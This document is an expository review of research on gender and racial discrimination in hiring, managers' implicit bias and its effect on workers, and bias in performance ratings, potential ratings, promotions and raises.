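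American data show the same asymmetry. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 experiments with 243,202 applications and found no significant difference between men and women on average. But employers favoured women more in occupations with a larger share of women. The table converts some of their estimates into callback ratios (men's rate divided by women's), so a figure below 1 means employers favoured women.

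| Occupation | Callback ratio, men to women | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Administrative work | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Customer service | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Information technology | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.08 |
| Management | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
| Engineer | 1.58 | 0.84 to 2.97 |
| Lawyer | 1.75 | 0.76 to 4.06 |

Men did much worse than women as nurses and in administrative jobs. The ratios for engineers and lawyers suggest a large bias against women, but they are so imprecise that there may be no bias. Men had no statistically significant advantage in any of the 27 occupations. Women did about as well as men in information technology, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of lack of fit.

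Galos and Coppock argued that the pattern hurts women more than men overall, because male-dominated occupations pay better, but they lacked the wage data to check whether bias rises with pay. Park and Oh checked this for the United States and found that neither an occupation's median wage nor its prestige predicted whether employers favoured men. A job's association with one sex seems to matter more than its status, which is more consistent with the lack-of-fit explanation than with a general belief that women are less competent.

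Both analyses mostly cover early-career jobs, so they barely test the theories' predictions about leadership. Galos and Coppock mention one exception, an experiment in which women received fewer callbacks than men when they applied for a job above their current level. Most written applications also reveal little about how assertive someone is, so the penalty that Rudman and Glick found could be common in interviews without affecting callbacks.

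### Gender combined with race

The stereotype of women as gentle may be a stereotype of White women specifically. American stereotypes often portray Black women as dominant and Asian men as passive. If employers apply these stereotypes, they should see Black women as a better fit for male-typed jobs than White women, and Asian men as a better fit for female-typed jobs than White men.

Di Stasio and Larsen tested these predictions with applications from the same European project as Veit and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies are not independent. The percentages below are callback rates. "Majority" means White applicants without a migration background, and "minority" means all other applicants, including White applicants with foreign roots.

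| Job | Women in the occupation | Majority women | Majority men | Minority women | Minority men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | 3% | 49% | 60% | 35% | 44% |
| Software developer | 15% | 61% | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| Sales representative | 37% | 35% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| Cook | 45% | 43% | 45% | 32% | 31% |
| Shop assistant | 66% | 29% | 15% | 18% | 14% |
| Receptionist | 73% | 41% | 26% | 27% | 23% |
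| Payroll clerk | 75% | 28% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Hairdresser | 88% | 41% | 39% | 29% | 31% |

Majority women had a large advantage as shop assistants, receptionists and payroll clerks, but minority women had only a small one. Women had almost no advantage in hairdressing, the occupation in the study with the highest share of women, and employers of software developers slightly preferred majority women to majority men. The share of women in an occupation is therefore an imperfect predictor of which gender employers prefer.

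In Di Stasio and Larsen's statistical model, majority women did better relative to men in occupations with more women, but Black women did not. Nor were Black women better off in male-typed jobs, although the stereotype that they are dominant predicts that they would be. By the model's estimates, they were about 11 points behind majority women whatever the proportion of women in the occupation. Asian men faced no clear penalty in female-typed jobs, but neither did other minority men. Employers in those jobs called back so few men of any background that there was little room for a racial gap.

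Park and Oh found a similar difference in the United States. White women received more callbacks than White men in female-dominated occupations, but Black women had no comparable advantage over Black men. The difference between the races was statistically significant, although the estimates for Black applicants were imprecise. Galos and Coppock's worldwide data show the opposite pattern, with a slope of 9.1 for minority applicants and 5.7 for majority applicants, but chance could explain that difference.

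"Minority" covers very different groups in that worldwide comparison, so the American and European results are more informative about Black women. They suggest that women's advantage in applying for female-typed jobs is largest for White women. Neither Di Stasio and Larsen nor Park and Oh measured employers' beliefs, so these results do not show that employers see Black women as too dominant for such jobs.

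## Managers' own biases and the performance of their workers

A widely shared stereotype can help explain why a group does badly on average, but not why one recruiter rejects an applicant whom another would interview. To explain that, researchers have to measure individual recruiters' and managers' beliefs and compare them with how they act. People who think badly of a minority have reasons to hide it, so asking them directly may not work. Several teams have therefore used a reaction-time test.

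### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) gave a version of it to managers in French supermarkets. Names and adjectives appeared on a screen one at a time, and the managers sorted each to the left or right as fast as they could. The names were typically French, such as Jean, or North African, such as Ahmed. The adjectives described good employees ("reliable") or bad ones ("incompetent").

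In one round, French names went to the same side as the negative adjectives. In another, North African names did. A manager who associates North African workers with bad work should sort faster when those names and the negative adjectives share a side. The usual score, *D*, is:

*D* = (average time when French names share a side with negative adjectives − average time when North African names do) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times across both rounds

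For example, if a manager averages 900 milliseconds in one round and 780 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, the score is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting a high score just because their times vary a lot. By convention, a score between −0.15 and 0.15 means little or no bias, a score up to 0.35 means a slight bias, and a higher score means a moderate to severe bias.

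These labels may overstate what the test measures. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), a review of the test and its alternatives, points out that the result is only a difference in response times, not discrimination. It may not even show racial bias, since people might also sort faster because one set of names stands out more. Few people work out how to fake the test, but its scores are unstable. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about .56, so someone labeled "moderate" one day may be labeled "slight" on another.

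### Testing recruiters after a field experiment

In *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring* (2010), the Swedish economist Dan-Olof Rooth linked recruiters' scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to their real decisions. He used two correspondence experiments in which employers had received applications with Arabic-sounding and Swedish-sounding men's names. He then gave the IAT to some of the recruiters, who had not known that the applications were part of an experiment. A recruiter whose score was one standard deviation more negative towards Arab men was five percentage points less likely to invite an Arab applicant. The recruiters' answers to direct questions correlated only weakly with their IAT scores.

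Rooth used the same design to study weight in *Automatically Activated Stereotypes and Differential Treatment Against the Obese in Hiring* (2008). In 2006, he answered 985 job advertisements in Stockholm and Gothenburg, for jobs ranging from restaurant work to accountancy. Each employer received two equally good applications, one with a photograph of an obese face and the other with a photograph of a normal-weight face. Employers invited neither applicant for 566 jobs, both for 248 and only one for 171.

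Of the recruiters who later took the test, 82% had at least a moderate tendency to associate obese people with being lazy or incompetent. Recruiters with stronger associations were less likely to invite the obese applicant. 56% of recruiters openly said they would rather hire someone of normal weight, which was legal in Sweden. These stated preferences did not predict whom they invited and hardly correlated with their test scores (.08). Jens Agerström and Rooth later published this research as *The role of automatic obesity stereotypes in real hiring discrimination* (2011).

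Participation was low in both projects. In the obesity study, Rooth offered recruiters randomly chosen rewards of different sizes for taking part, and found no sign that those who agreed were unusual. This check is sensible, but it can't cover recruiters who would have refused any reward. The result also depends on a limited number of unequal decisions, because only employers who invited just one of the two applicants treated them differently, and not all of those employers took the test.

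Rooth suggests that automatic associations matter most when recruiters screen applications quickly or are tired. A Dutch team tested a similar idea in *A Suppression Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening*, but measured people's stated prejudice instead of using the IAT. Among 482 participants who evaluated a résumé, the more prejudiced were less willing to invite a Dutch-Moroccan applicant, but only if they were under high time pressure or worked for an organisation that was relatively unfriendly to diversity. A second study, with 255 participants, did not replicate this, so it remains unclear when a recruiter's prejudice affects the decision.

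### Cold interviewers and poor interviews

Applicants who get an interview may still suffer from the interviewer's expectations, because how someone performs in a conversation depends partly on the other person. In *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (1974), Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in two experiments. In the first, White interviewers kept a greater physical distance, made more speech errors and ended the interview sooner with Black applicants than with White applicants.

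The other experiment tested how such treatment affects applicants. All the applicants were White, and the researchers trained the interviewers to behave in either the colder or the warmer way. Judges thought that applicants who had met a cold interviewer performed worse. According to the University of Oregon's summary of the study, these applicants also made more speech errors, sat further away, and rated the interviewer as less friendly and less competent.

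Because the researchers used only White applicants and assigned their treatment at random, a sceptic could not attribute the results to a difference in ability between Black and White applicants. But both experiments were small, and neither measured the interviewers' stereotypes. The trained interviewers also displayed several cold behaviours at once, so the second experiment cannot show how much harm a real interviewer's milder, more variable coldness would do.

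Later researchers have tested parts of this process. *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction* (Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner, 2002) found that White people's stated racial attitudes predicted bias in what they said to a Black partner. Glover and colleagues cite that study and others as evidence that people with stronger implicit biases talk less to members of the minority, hesitate more and seem less friendly. *Personality and False Expectations in Interviews* (Labato, Charoensap-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) studied 61 pairs in virtual mock interviews. The researchers gave interviewers false information about how friendly the applicant was, and the expectation still fulfilled itself. This supports the general idea, but the experiment was not about race.

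The effect of interviewers' expectations also depends on their goals. In *When interviewers desire to confirm negative expectations*, a study of simulated job interviews, interviewers who wanted to be accurate questioned unpromising applicants more thoroughly, which reduced the effect of their expectations. Interviewers who wanted to confirm their expectations asked these applicants relatively few questions, and the applicants performed poorly. But those interviewers also treated them more warmly, so an applicant could leave without realising they had been given little chance to do well.

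### Cashiers who work under different managers

Glover and colleagues looked for similar effects in ordinary work by studying 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French supermarket chain, all on six-month contracts. Employers in France are not allowed to ask workers about their ethnicity, so the researchers used names to identify those of North African or Sub-Saharan African origin, who made up 28% of the cashiers. Of the 119 managers who took the IAT, 66% had a moderate to severe bias against North African names, and 4% favoured them.

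In most companies, comparing workers under biased and unbiased managers would prove little, because workers may avoid certain managers and managers may choose their staff. But these new cashiers could not state a preference about their hours. A computer program assigned their shifts to match expected demand, and the cashiers worked with different managers on different days. The managers were rarely involved in hiring them. Minority and majority cashiers had equally biased managers, on average, and worked at similar times of day.

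The researchers could therefore compare each cashier with the same cashier on other days. In simplified form, they estimated:

performance = the cashier's usual level + *b* × manager's bias + *c* × manager's bias (for minority cashiers only) + shift conditions

The coefficient *b* captures anything about biased managers that affects all cashiers, such as managing poorly. The coefficient *c* is the additional change for minority cashiers. The table gives *c* for an increase of one standard deviation, or 0.36 points, in the manager's *D* score.

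| Outcome | Average | Additional change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked beyond the schedule | About 0 minutes | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

All four changes are statistically significant. The lost time came mostly from minority cashiers not staying on after their shifts. If absences are included, they worked about eight minutes less per day for each standard deviation of bias. The average manager was 1.35 standard deviations above zero bias, so removing the bias would add about 11 minutes to a shift of just over seven hours, or 2.5% more working time and pay. Because the IAT is unreliable, Glover and colleagues think the true effects may be about 1.8 times as large (1 ÷ 0.56).

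These changes are relative to majority cashiers, who seemed to scan slightly faster (0.14 items per minute) under more biased managers. About half of the 0.28 difference may therefore come from majority cashiers speeding up, although that increase could be due to chance. If the increase is real, biased managers may be better at motivating staff in general but fail to motivate minority cashiers, or they may give majority cashiers extra attention.

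The schedule also randomised only which manager a cashier worked with, not how biased that manager was. Managers with high scores might differ in some other way that affects minority workers in particular. The results held when the researchers controlled for managers' age, sex, rank and minority status, but they could not control for everything. Managers took the test about 17 months after the shifts, so taking it could not have changed how they treated these cashiers, but years of experience with minority workers might have shaped their scores. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

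### Less contact rather than hostility

To check whether bad treatment by biased managers explained the results for minority cashiers, the researchers telephoned former cashiers and asked them to rank their managers on various points. About half responded. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers had disliked them, given them worse breaks or made them less confident. Biased managers were also less likely to ask them to clean, which cashiers usually consider the worst task.

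Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers. A manager has to talk to a cashier to send them to clean or ask them to stay late, and a manager who feels awkward around minorities, or expects little from them, may not bother. The effects were also concentrated in shops with fewer minority workers, where managers could more easily avoid those workers.

The direct evidence that biased managers had less contact with minority cashiers is weaker. The researchers used cashiers' memory of a manager as a sign of how much contact they had had. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's bias, minority cashiers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember the manager relative to majority cashiers, a marginally significant difference. It arose mainly because majority cashiers were slightly more likely to remember biased managers. Minority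 cashiers were about equally likely to remember biased and unbiased managers.

Cashiers scanned 1.5 more items per minute when they worked with a manager they later remembered. Multiplying the two figures, as in the mediation analyses of mothers and unemployed applicants, gives 0.015 × 1.5 ≈ 0.02 items per minute, less than a tenth of the 0.28 to be explained. The true share could be much larger, because remembering a manager a year or more later is a crude measure of contact. Still, the case for the explanation depends more on the cleaning duties and unworked overtime than on whether cashiers remembered their managers.

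### Whether expectations are powerful

The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that his colleagues exaggerate the power of self-fulfilling prophecies. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, he concludes that these prophecies are real but usually "weak, fragile, and fleeting", and that several classic studies of expectations failed to replicate. In his view, expectations match people's later performance mostly because they were accurate in the first place.

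The supermarket results partly support him. A drop of 0.28 items per minute is only 1.5% of a cashier's speed and about a tenth of the standard deviation between shifts. But accurate expectations cannot explain why the same cashier did worse on days with a more biased manager. The effects did not fade quickly either. Minority cashiers scanned more slowly during the rest of the week, when they should have worked faster if they were only saving their effort for better managers.

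Small effects on several parts of a job can also add up. Glover and colleagues combined working time, scanning speed and time per customer to estimate how many customers each cashier served. Overall, minority and majority cashiers served about the same number, roughly 162 a day. On days when they worked mostly with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 14 (9%) more customers than majority cashiers. This estimate is imprecise because few managers were unbiased and it covers only 301 shifts across both groups.

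### How well the test predicts behaviour

Rooth's and Glover's results are more favourable to the IAT than most research on it. In 2009, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* pooled the studies then available and found that the test had a correlation of .24 with behaviour between Black and White people, compared with .12 for direct questions. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, used a wider set of outcomes and found a correlation of .15. By 2019, according to the blog Replication Index, the estimate had fallen to .10. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) found an average of .08 across 250 outcomes.

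A correlation of .10 explains 1% of the variance in behaviour. The unreliability of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) accounts for little of this weakness, because correcting for a retest correlation of .56 raises .10 only to about .13. Direct questions are also weak predictors. *Relationship between the Implicit Association Test and intergroup behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. In a model that included both measures, the IAT had a coefficient of .14 and direct questions one of .11, though results varied greatly between studies. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021) argues in reply that even a perfectly reliable IAT would add only about 2% of explained variance, and that Kurdi and colleagues did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

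Defenders answer that small effects matter when they affect many people or recur often. Rooth's study shows how both sides can be right. If employers invite a quarter of Arab applicants to interviews, a change of five percentage points per standard deviation of bias corresponds to a correlation of only about .12. Yet a recruiter one standard deviation more biased than average would invite a fifth fewer Arab applicants than the average recruiter.

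The correlation is too low for the test to be used to identify biased recruiters. If scores and discrimination correlate at .10, about 53% of recruiters with above-average scores will also discriminate more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Removing high scorers from hiring would be unfair to many of them and would leave most of the discrimination in place.

Defenders of the test also reply that average scores are more stable than individual ones. Much of the day-to-day change in one person's score is noise, which cancels out when researchers average the scores of many people in a city or company. This can make the test useful for comparing places, and it helps explain how Glover and colleagues could detect a pattern across 119 managers from one noisy score each. But a stable average is weak evidence about any one manager, and it may reflect the associations common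 in a place more than the lasting beliefs of the people there.

It is also unclear whether the associations cause the behaviour. If they do, changing people's scores should change how they act. *A meta-analysis of procedures to change implicit measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) found that scores can be changed without reliably changing behaviour. Most of the procedures were brief, so a lasting change in someone's associations might affect behaviour more. For now, a manager's score is better as evidence that the manager treats minority workers differently than as an explanation of why.

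### Accurate records of unequal conditions

A time clock recorded when the supermarkets' cashiers came and went, and the tills recorded how fast each cashier scanned, so these performance records did not depend on anyone's opinion. Each week the shops posted everyone's scanning speed in the break room. The company used these figures, along with managers' observations, to decide which cashiers to keep after six months, and it could dismiss those with repeated absences.

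The figures could be accurate and still be unfair to minority cashiers. They showed the two groups performing equally well, although minority cashiers would probably have done better under unbiased managers. An employer who concluded from such records that minority applicants needed better qualifications would be judging correctly how they perform in these shops but underestimating what they can do. Glover and colleagues suspect that the company did set a higher standard for minority applicants. Among the cashiers they surveyed, 16% of minority workers had education beyond high school, compared with 5% of the others.

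A common test for bias checks whether equally productive workers get equal ratings or pay. It can detect evaluators who rate the same work differently, but it misses any bias that has already lowered the workers' performance. Software that learns from past performance records can repeat this error.

A company whose staff rotate between managers can look for this problem without the IAT, by checking whether the performance gap between minority and majority workers changes with the manager on duty. Judging any one manager would take a lot of data. Glover and colleagues had only about 21 shifts per cashier, and a cashier who misses 1.6% of shifts would probably miss none of those 21.

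## Performance ratings, written reviews and promotion

Few jobs record performance as exactly as a supermarket till does, so most employers depend on a manager's opinion, recorded as a score, a written review or both. A stereotype can distort that opinion. It can also affect how the manager expresses it and how others in the company use the score or review to decide on raises and promotions.

### Judging people against their own group

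In the early 1990s, the psychologist Monica Biernat and her co-authors developed the theory of shifting standards. Words such as "tall" or "good" have no fixed meaning, so people interpret them relative to what they expect of a person's group. Most people would consider a 1.78-metre woman tall, but not a man of the same height. If they estimate height in metres, they have to use the same standard for both.

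A made-up example shows how this can affect a review. Suppose a manager believes that salesmen average 50 sales a month and saleswomen 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A man and a woman do equally good work, and an observer without stereotypes would estimate from it that each makes 55 sales a month. The manager combines that estimate with the average for the person's group, as in Bartoš and colleagues' formula, and gives the estimate a weight of 0.8.

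| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the work suggests | 55 | 55 |
| Sales the manager expects of the group | 50 | 40 |
| Manager's estimate | 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 | 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 52 |
| Estimate compared with expectation | 0.4 standard deviations above | 1.2 standard deviations above |
| Verdict, if "excellent" means more than 1 above | Good | Excellent |

The woman gets the better review, but the manager thinks the man sells more and will choose him if only one can be promoted. Praise is therefore poor evidence that a manager has no stereotype. Numerical ratings may not help, because a manager can also give 5 out of 5 to a woman who seems outstanding for a woman.

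In 1997, Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz argued that groups with a reputation for low ability face lower minimum standards but higher standards for proving ability. The example shows both effects. The woman beats expectations with any estimate above 40. But the manager will conclude that she sells 60 a month only if the estimate from her work is 65, compared with 62.5 for a man.

*The Language of Performance Evaluations* (Biernat, Tocci and Williams, 2012) found a similar mismatch between words and numbers in reviews of junior lawyers at a Wall Street law firm. Male supervisors gave men higher scores on the numerical ratings that mattered for promotion, but used more positive words about women's performance in their written comments. Comments about technical competence predicted men's scores better than women's, while comments about warmth predicted women's scores better than men's.

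This mismatch is consistent with shifting standards, but politeness could also produce it. A supervisor who is reluctant to criticise a woman in writing might express a low opinion only in the score. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good each lawyer was, so they could not rule out real differences between the men's and women's work.

### Ten points or six

The design of a rating scale can affect the gender gap in ratings. In *Scaling Down Inequality* (2019), the sociologists Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik studied about 105,000 student ratings of 369 instructors at a North American university that switched its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, men received the top score in about 31% of ratings on the ten-point scale, and women in about 20%. On the six-point scale, both received the top score in a little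 over 40% of ratings.

Something else at the university might have changed at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. All participants read the same lecture transcript, but the researchers randomly varied the instructor's gender and the number of points on the scale. Men again received higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, but not on the six-point scale.

Rivera and Tilcsik suggest that people associate a 10 out of 10, but not a 6 out of 6, with brilliance, which they more readily attribute to men. If they are right, the shorter scale gave students less opportunity to express their opinions of instructors but did not change those opinions. That may be enough for a university that uses the scores to decide on promotions, but a shorter scale also makes it harder to distinguish very good teachers from exceptional ones.

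### Credit for shared success

A good result does not always change an evaluator's opinion of the person who achieved it. Someone who thinks little of a group can put a member's success down to luck, unusual effort or help from others. Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller described the luck explanation in the title of their 1974 experiment, *What Is Skill for the Male Is Luck for the Female*. Janet Swim and Lawrence Sanna pooled later experiments in 1996 and found that differences in how people explained men's and women's successes were mostly small.

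Individual contributions are harder to judge in joint work, because others may not know who did what. In *No Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2005), Madeline Heilman and Michelle Haynes had participants read about a man and a woman who had done well together on a stereotypically male task. Participants rated the woman as less competent, less influential and less likely to have taken the lead, although they had no information that the man had contributed more.

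The difference disappeared when participants learned how well each person had done individually, when the way the task was structured made each person's contribution clear, or when they had strong evidence that the woman had done well before. This suggests that participants used the stereotype in place of missing information. A participant who simply wanted to favour men could still have done so with the fuller information, though it would have been harder to justify.

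Heather Sarsons and co-authors found a comparable pattern among academic economists in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2021). Coauthored papers improved women's chances of tenure less than men's, particularly when the women's coauthors were men. Solo-authored papers helped women about as much as men. This evidence comes from real careers, but tenure committees may know things about a collaboration that researchers can't see in a list of publications.

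### High performance and low potential

Past performance only partly determines who is promoted, because the next job may need different skills. Many large companies therefore ask managers to rate employees' potential separately. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) analysed such ratings for 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Supervisors rated each employee's performance and potential as low, medium or high. They had little guidance on what potential meant, and employees did not see the ratings.

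Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. The table uses figures from the *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) and leaves out employees with low performance ratings.

| Performance | Potential | Share of men | Share of women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
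| Medium | Low | 43% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| High | Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | Medium | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| High | Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Medium | High | 3% | 2% | 21% | 25% |
| High | High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |

High performance ratings did little for employees' chances of promotion unless their potential was rated at least medium. Employees rated high on performance and low on potential, known informally as "workhorses", were promoted about half as often as those rated medium on both. Women were a third more likely than men to be workhorses.

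The annual promotion rate was 12.6% for men and 11.0% for women. Holding potential ratings constant reduced this gap by 53%. When the researchers compared employees with the same performance ratings, potential ratings explained 48% of the gap, or 33% when they also controlled for age, race, length of service and location. As in other mediation analyses, these percentages do not prove that the ratings caused the promotions, because a supervisor who already has someone in mind for a vacancy can raise that person's potential rating.

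The Japan Times' *Stereotypes hold women back* (2021) argued that both the size of the study's effect and its interpretation could be challenged. The gap in any one year is indeed modest. If the two promotion rates stayed constant for ten years, about 74% of men and 69% of women would be promoted at least once.

### Whether the ratings were right

A rating of potential is a forecast, so later performance can test it. Among employees with the same ratings, women's performance ratings the following year were 0.033 points higher than men's on the three-point scale. They should have been equal if the lower ratings of women's potential were accurate. The result was similar among employees who had just been promoted, so women also did better in new jobs.

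A difference of 0.033 points is small, but so are the differences that potential ratings predicted. Among employees with the same performance rating, those with medium potential scored 0.091 points higher the next year than those with low potential. Women therefore did as well as men whose potential rating was about a third of a step higher. Even so, at the next review, supervisors again gave women lower potential ratings than men who had started with the same ratings.

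One objection is that the later performance scores are also supervisors' opinions, which shifting standards could distort. If supervisors expect less of women, they may rate a woman's ordinary work as good. Women would then seem to outperform their forecasts every year, even if the forecasts were accurate.

To check this, Benson and colleagues looked at 1,062 employees who had both kinds of rating and individual sales figures. Women sold about 10% more than men relative to targets the company set centrally. They also had higher performance ratings and lower potential ratings. The sales figures make it unlikely that generous marking explains women's higher performance ratings, at least among these employees. But these employees were a small part of the workforce, and being good at sales is weak evidence of being good at managing people.

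Comparing the average performance of promoted men and women can also mislead. Suppose a company promotes everyone with a score above 70. If many men score 90 and most promoted women score 75, the promoted men will perform better on average, even though the company held both groups to the same standard. Economists use an outcome test, which compares the men and women who only just got promoted. If these women perform better than these men, the company has probably set a higher standard for women.

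To identify such people, Benson and colleagues looked at times when the chain was promoting many employees with the same job title at other locations, because some employees promoted at such times would otherwise have missed out. They conclude that the women among them did better than the men. In the appendix, they estimate that promotion raised these women's next performance rating by 0.034 points and lowered the men's by 0.018. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of all employees.

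### Why women's potential ratings were lower

Women's lives outside work do not explain the gap in potential ratings well. Women were less likely than men to leave the company, and they took only about 0.05 months more leave per year. Benson and colleagues calculate that supervisors would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap. Family circumstances mattered more for promotions to another state. Women were much less likely than men to get these, and potential ratings explained only 12% of the difference. For promotions within a state, which made up about 90% of the total, potential ratings explained 77% of the difference.

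Supervisors may also have used the ratings to keep people from leaving. After missing a promotion, men were 32% more likely than usual to leave, and women were 12% more likely. Supervisors knew that men were more likely to leave, and employees at risk of leaving tended to get higher potential ratings. The description of the final version, *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), lists both this retention strategy and stereotyping as causes of women's lower ratings. However, supervisors' estimates of who might leave explain only about 12% to 14% of the gender gap in potential ratings.

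The evidence for stereotyping is less direct. The gap was larger in counties where fewer managers were women, which is consistent with supervisors there finding it harder to imagine a woman in charge. But those counties differ in many other ways, and nobody asked the supervisors what they believed.

Joyce He, Jon Jachimowicz and Celia Moore studied passion, a quality that supervisors may look for in employees. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *Her opportunities*, they examined a real talent review of 796 employees and found that men were more likely to be classed as having high potential. Evaluators thought passion less appropriate in women and took it as a stronger sign of diligence in men, especially men whose performance was good but not exceptional.

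Employees can also differ in the chances they have had to show their ability. *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, by Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, examined more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found a substantial promotion gap early in women's careers. Differences in who got to lead project teams were crucial in explaining the gap. A promotion committee that compared men and women with the same leadership experience might find no bias, because the unequal treatment happened earlier, when someone chose the team leaders.

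The potential ratings in the retail data did help predict performance, despite their bias, so abolishing them would probably make promotion decisions worse. In Benson and colleagues' simulations, ignoring both potential ratings and gender almost closed the promotion gap but lowered the expected performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance scores closed the gap and increased expected performance. But supervisors who knew about the adjustment could cancel it by giving women lower ratings.

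### Equal ratings and unequal raises

Even an unbiased rating can lead to unequal pay if someone else decides how large a raise it earns. Castilla (2008) tested this in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, using personnel records from a large American service company. Supervisors rated employees from 1 to 5 each year. A more senior manager then recommended raises, and the human resources department approved them. The records contained 38,832 evaluations of 8,818 employees between 1996 and 2003, excluding managers and the most senior professionals.

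Castilla found no significant gap in ratings between white men and women or minorities in the same kind of job and work unit. He then compared the salary growth of employees with the same rating, job title, unit, supervisor and education:

| Employees | Salary growth compared with the reference group |
|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.4% |
| Black employees, compared with white | −0.5% |
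| Hispanic employees, compared with white | −0.5% |
| Born outside the US, compared with US-born | −0.6% |

A rating of "outstanding" instead of "meets expectations" added about 1.8% to salary, and being a woman cancelled more than a fifth of that gain. Castilla also found that a higher rating increased salary less for Black employees than for white employees.

To show how the gaps accumulate, Castilla compares a man who gets a 10% raise every year with a woman who gets 9.96%. After ten years she earns 0.4% less. The example appears to understate his result about tenfold. His regression predicts the logarithm of this year's salary from last year's, so a coefficient of −0.004 means that a woman who starts the year on the same salary as a man ends it earning 0.4% less. If he got a 10% raise, hers would be about 9.6%, and after ten such years she would earn almost 4% less (0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.96). Few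 employees stayed that long, since the average length of service was 2.65 years.

Women and minorities born in the US were about as likely as white men to get a raise, but the amounts differed. Castilla thinks this is because colleagues can often see who got a raise but not how large it was, and because the senior managers did not have to justify the amounts. Human resources staff told him they checked the paperwork and did not change the recommendations. His explanation is plausible, but the company did not vary how transparent the process was, so the data can't be used to test it. The data also include only 262 promotions, too few to rule out a gap in promotions.

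The ratings may have been less equal than they looked. Castilla acknowledges that supervisors may have given women and minorities good ratings to seem fair, and that senior managers may then have discounted them. Under shifting standards, supervisors could give such ratings without meaning to. White men may also have performed better than their ratings suggested, and the senior managers may have known it. Castilla rejects this explanation because experiments have not found that evaluators underrate white men, but those experiments did not measure how well this company's employees worked.

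In later experiments with Stephen Benard, Castilla controlled performance directly. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How meritocratic is meritocracy?* (2015), 445 participants with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for fictitious employees. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger reward than a woman who performed equally well. One possible reason is that people who believe they work in a fair system watch their own decisions less carefully. The experiments tested reactions to a description of a company, so they do not show that merit pay increases bias in real companies.

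### What managers write

Written reviews can show which behaviour a manager noticed. Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, coded reviews at a Fortune 500 technology company for 88 features of language. They checked whether managers mentioned each feature equally often for men and women, which they call viewing, and whether it went with an equally good numerical rating for both, which they call valuing.

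Managers were equally likely to describe men and women as technically able, but more likely to see women as too aggressive and men as too soft. Business Insider reported early figures from the same Stanford research group, based on 125 reviews at a technology company. Managers there were nearly seven times more likely to tell men than women that their communication style was too soft, and women received two and a half times as much feedback about being aggressive as men did. Either prescriptive stereotypes or shifting standards could explain these criticisms, as they could the penalty that Rudman and Glick found for assertive women.

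The valuing results were less symmetrical. "Taking charge" went with the highest ratings for men but not for women. Nittle (2021), in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, describes further differences from the study:

| Description in the review | Relation to ratings |
|---|---|
| Visionary | No higher ratings for women |
| Needs to improve technical skills | Lower ratings for women, but not for men |
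| Helpful or considerate | More common for women, but did not lead to the top rating for either sex |
| Likeable personality | Higher ratings for women |
| Has a senior advocate | Better chance of a top rating for women, but not for men |

Warmth seemed to help women when it meant being likeable, or pleasant to deal with, but not when it meant being helpful to colleagues. Helpfulness may describe useful work that managers do not count as an achievement.

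With 88 features, about four would show a difference by chance at the usual significance threshold even if managers treated everyone the same, so the general pattern in the table is more reliable than the result for any single word. The coding also covers only what managers wrote, so it cannot show whether women helped colleagues more, or whether the men who "took charge" did so on more important projects.

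*Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, a newer study by Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, found that agentic language in performance reviews benefited women more than men, particularly women who outperformed. Linguists had annotated the reviews for communal and agentic language. An agentic description might help a woman more by removing a doubt the evaluator would not have had about a man. The finding on assertive language runs contrary to that of Correll and colleagues, possibly because they looked at specific behaviours, and taking charge may provoke more resistance than other agentic qualities such as confidence. The two results make it hard to give women general advice about which words they should want in a review.

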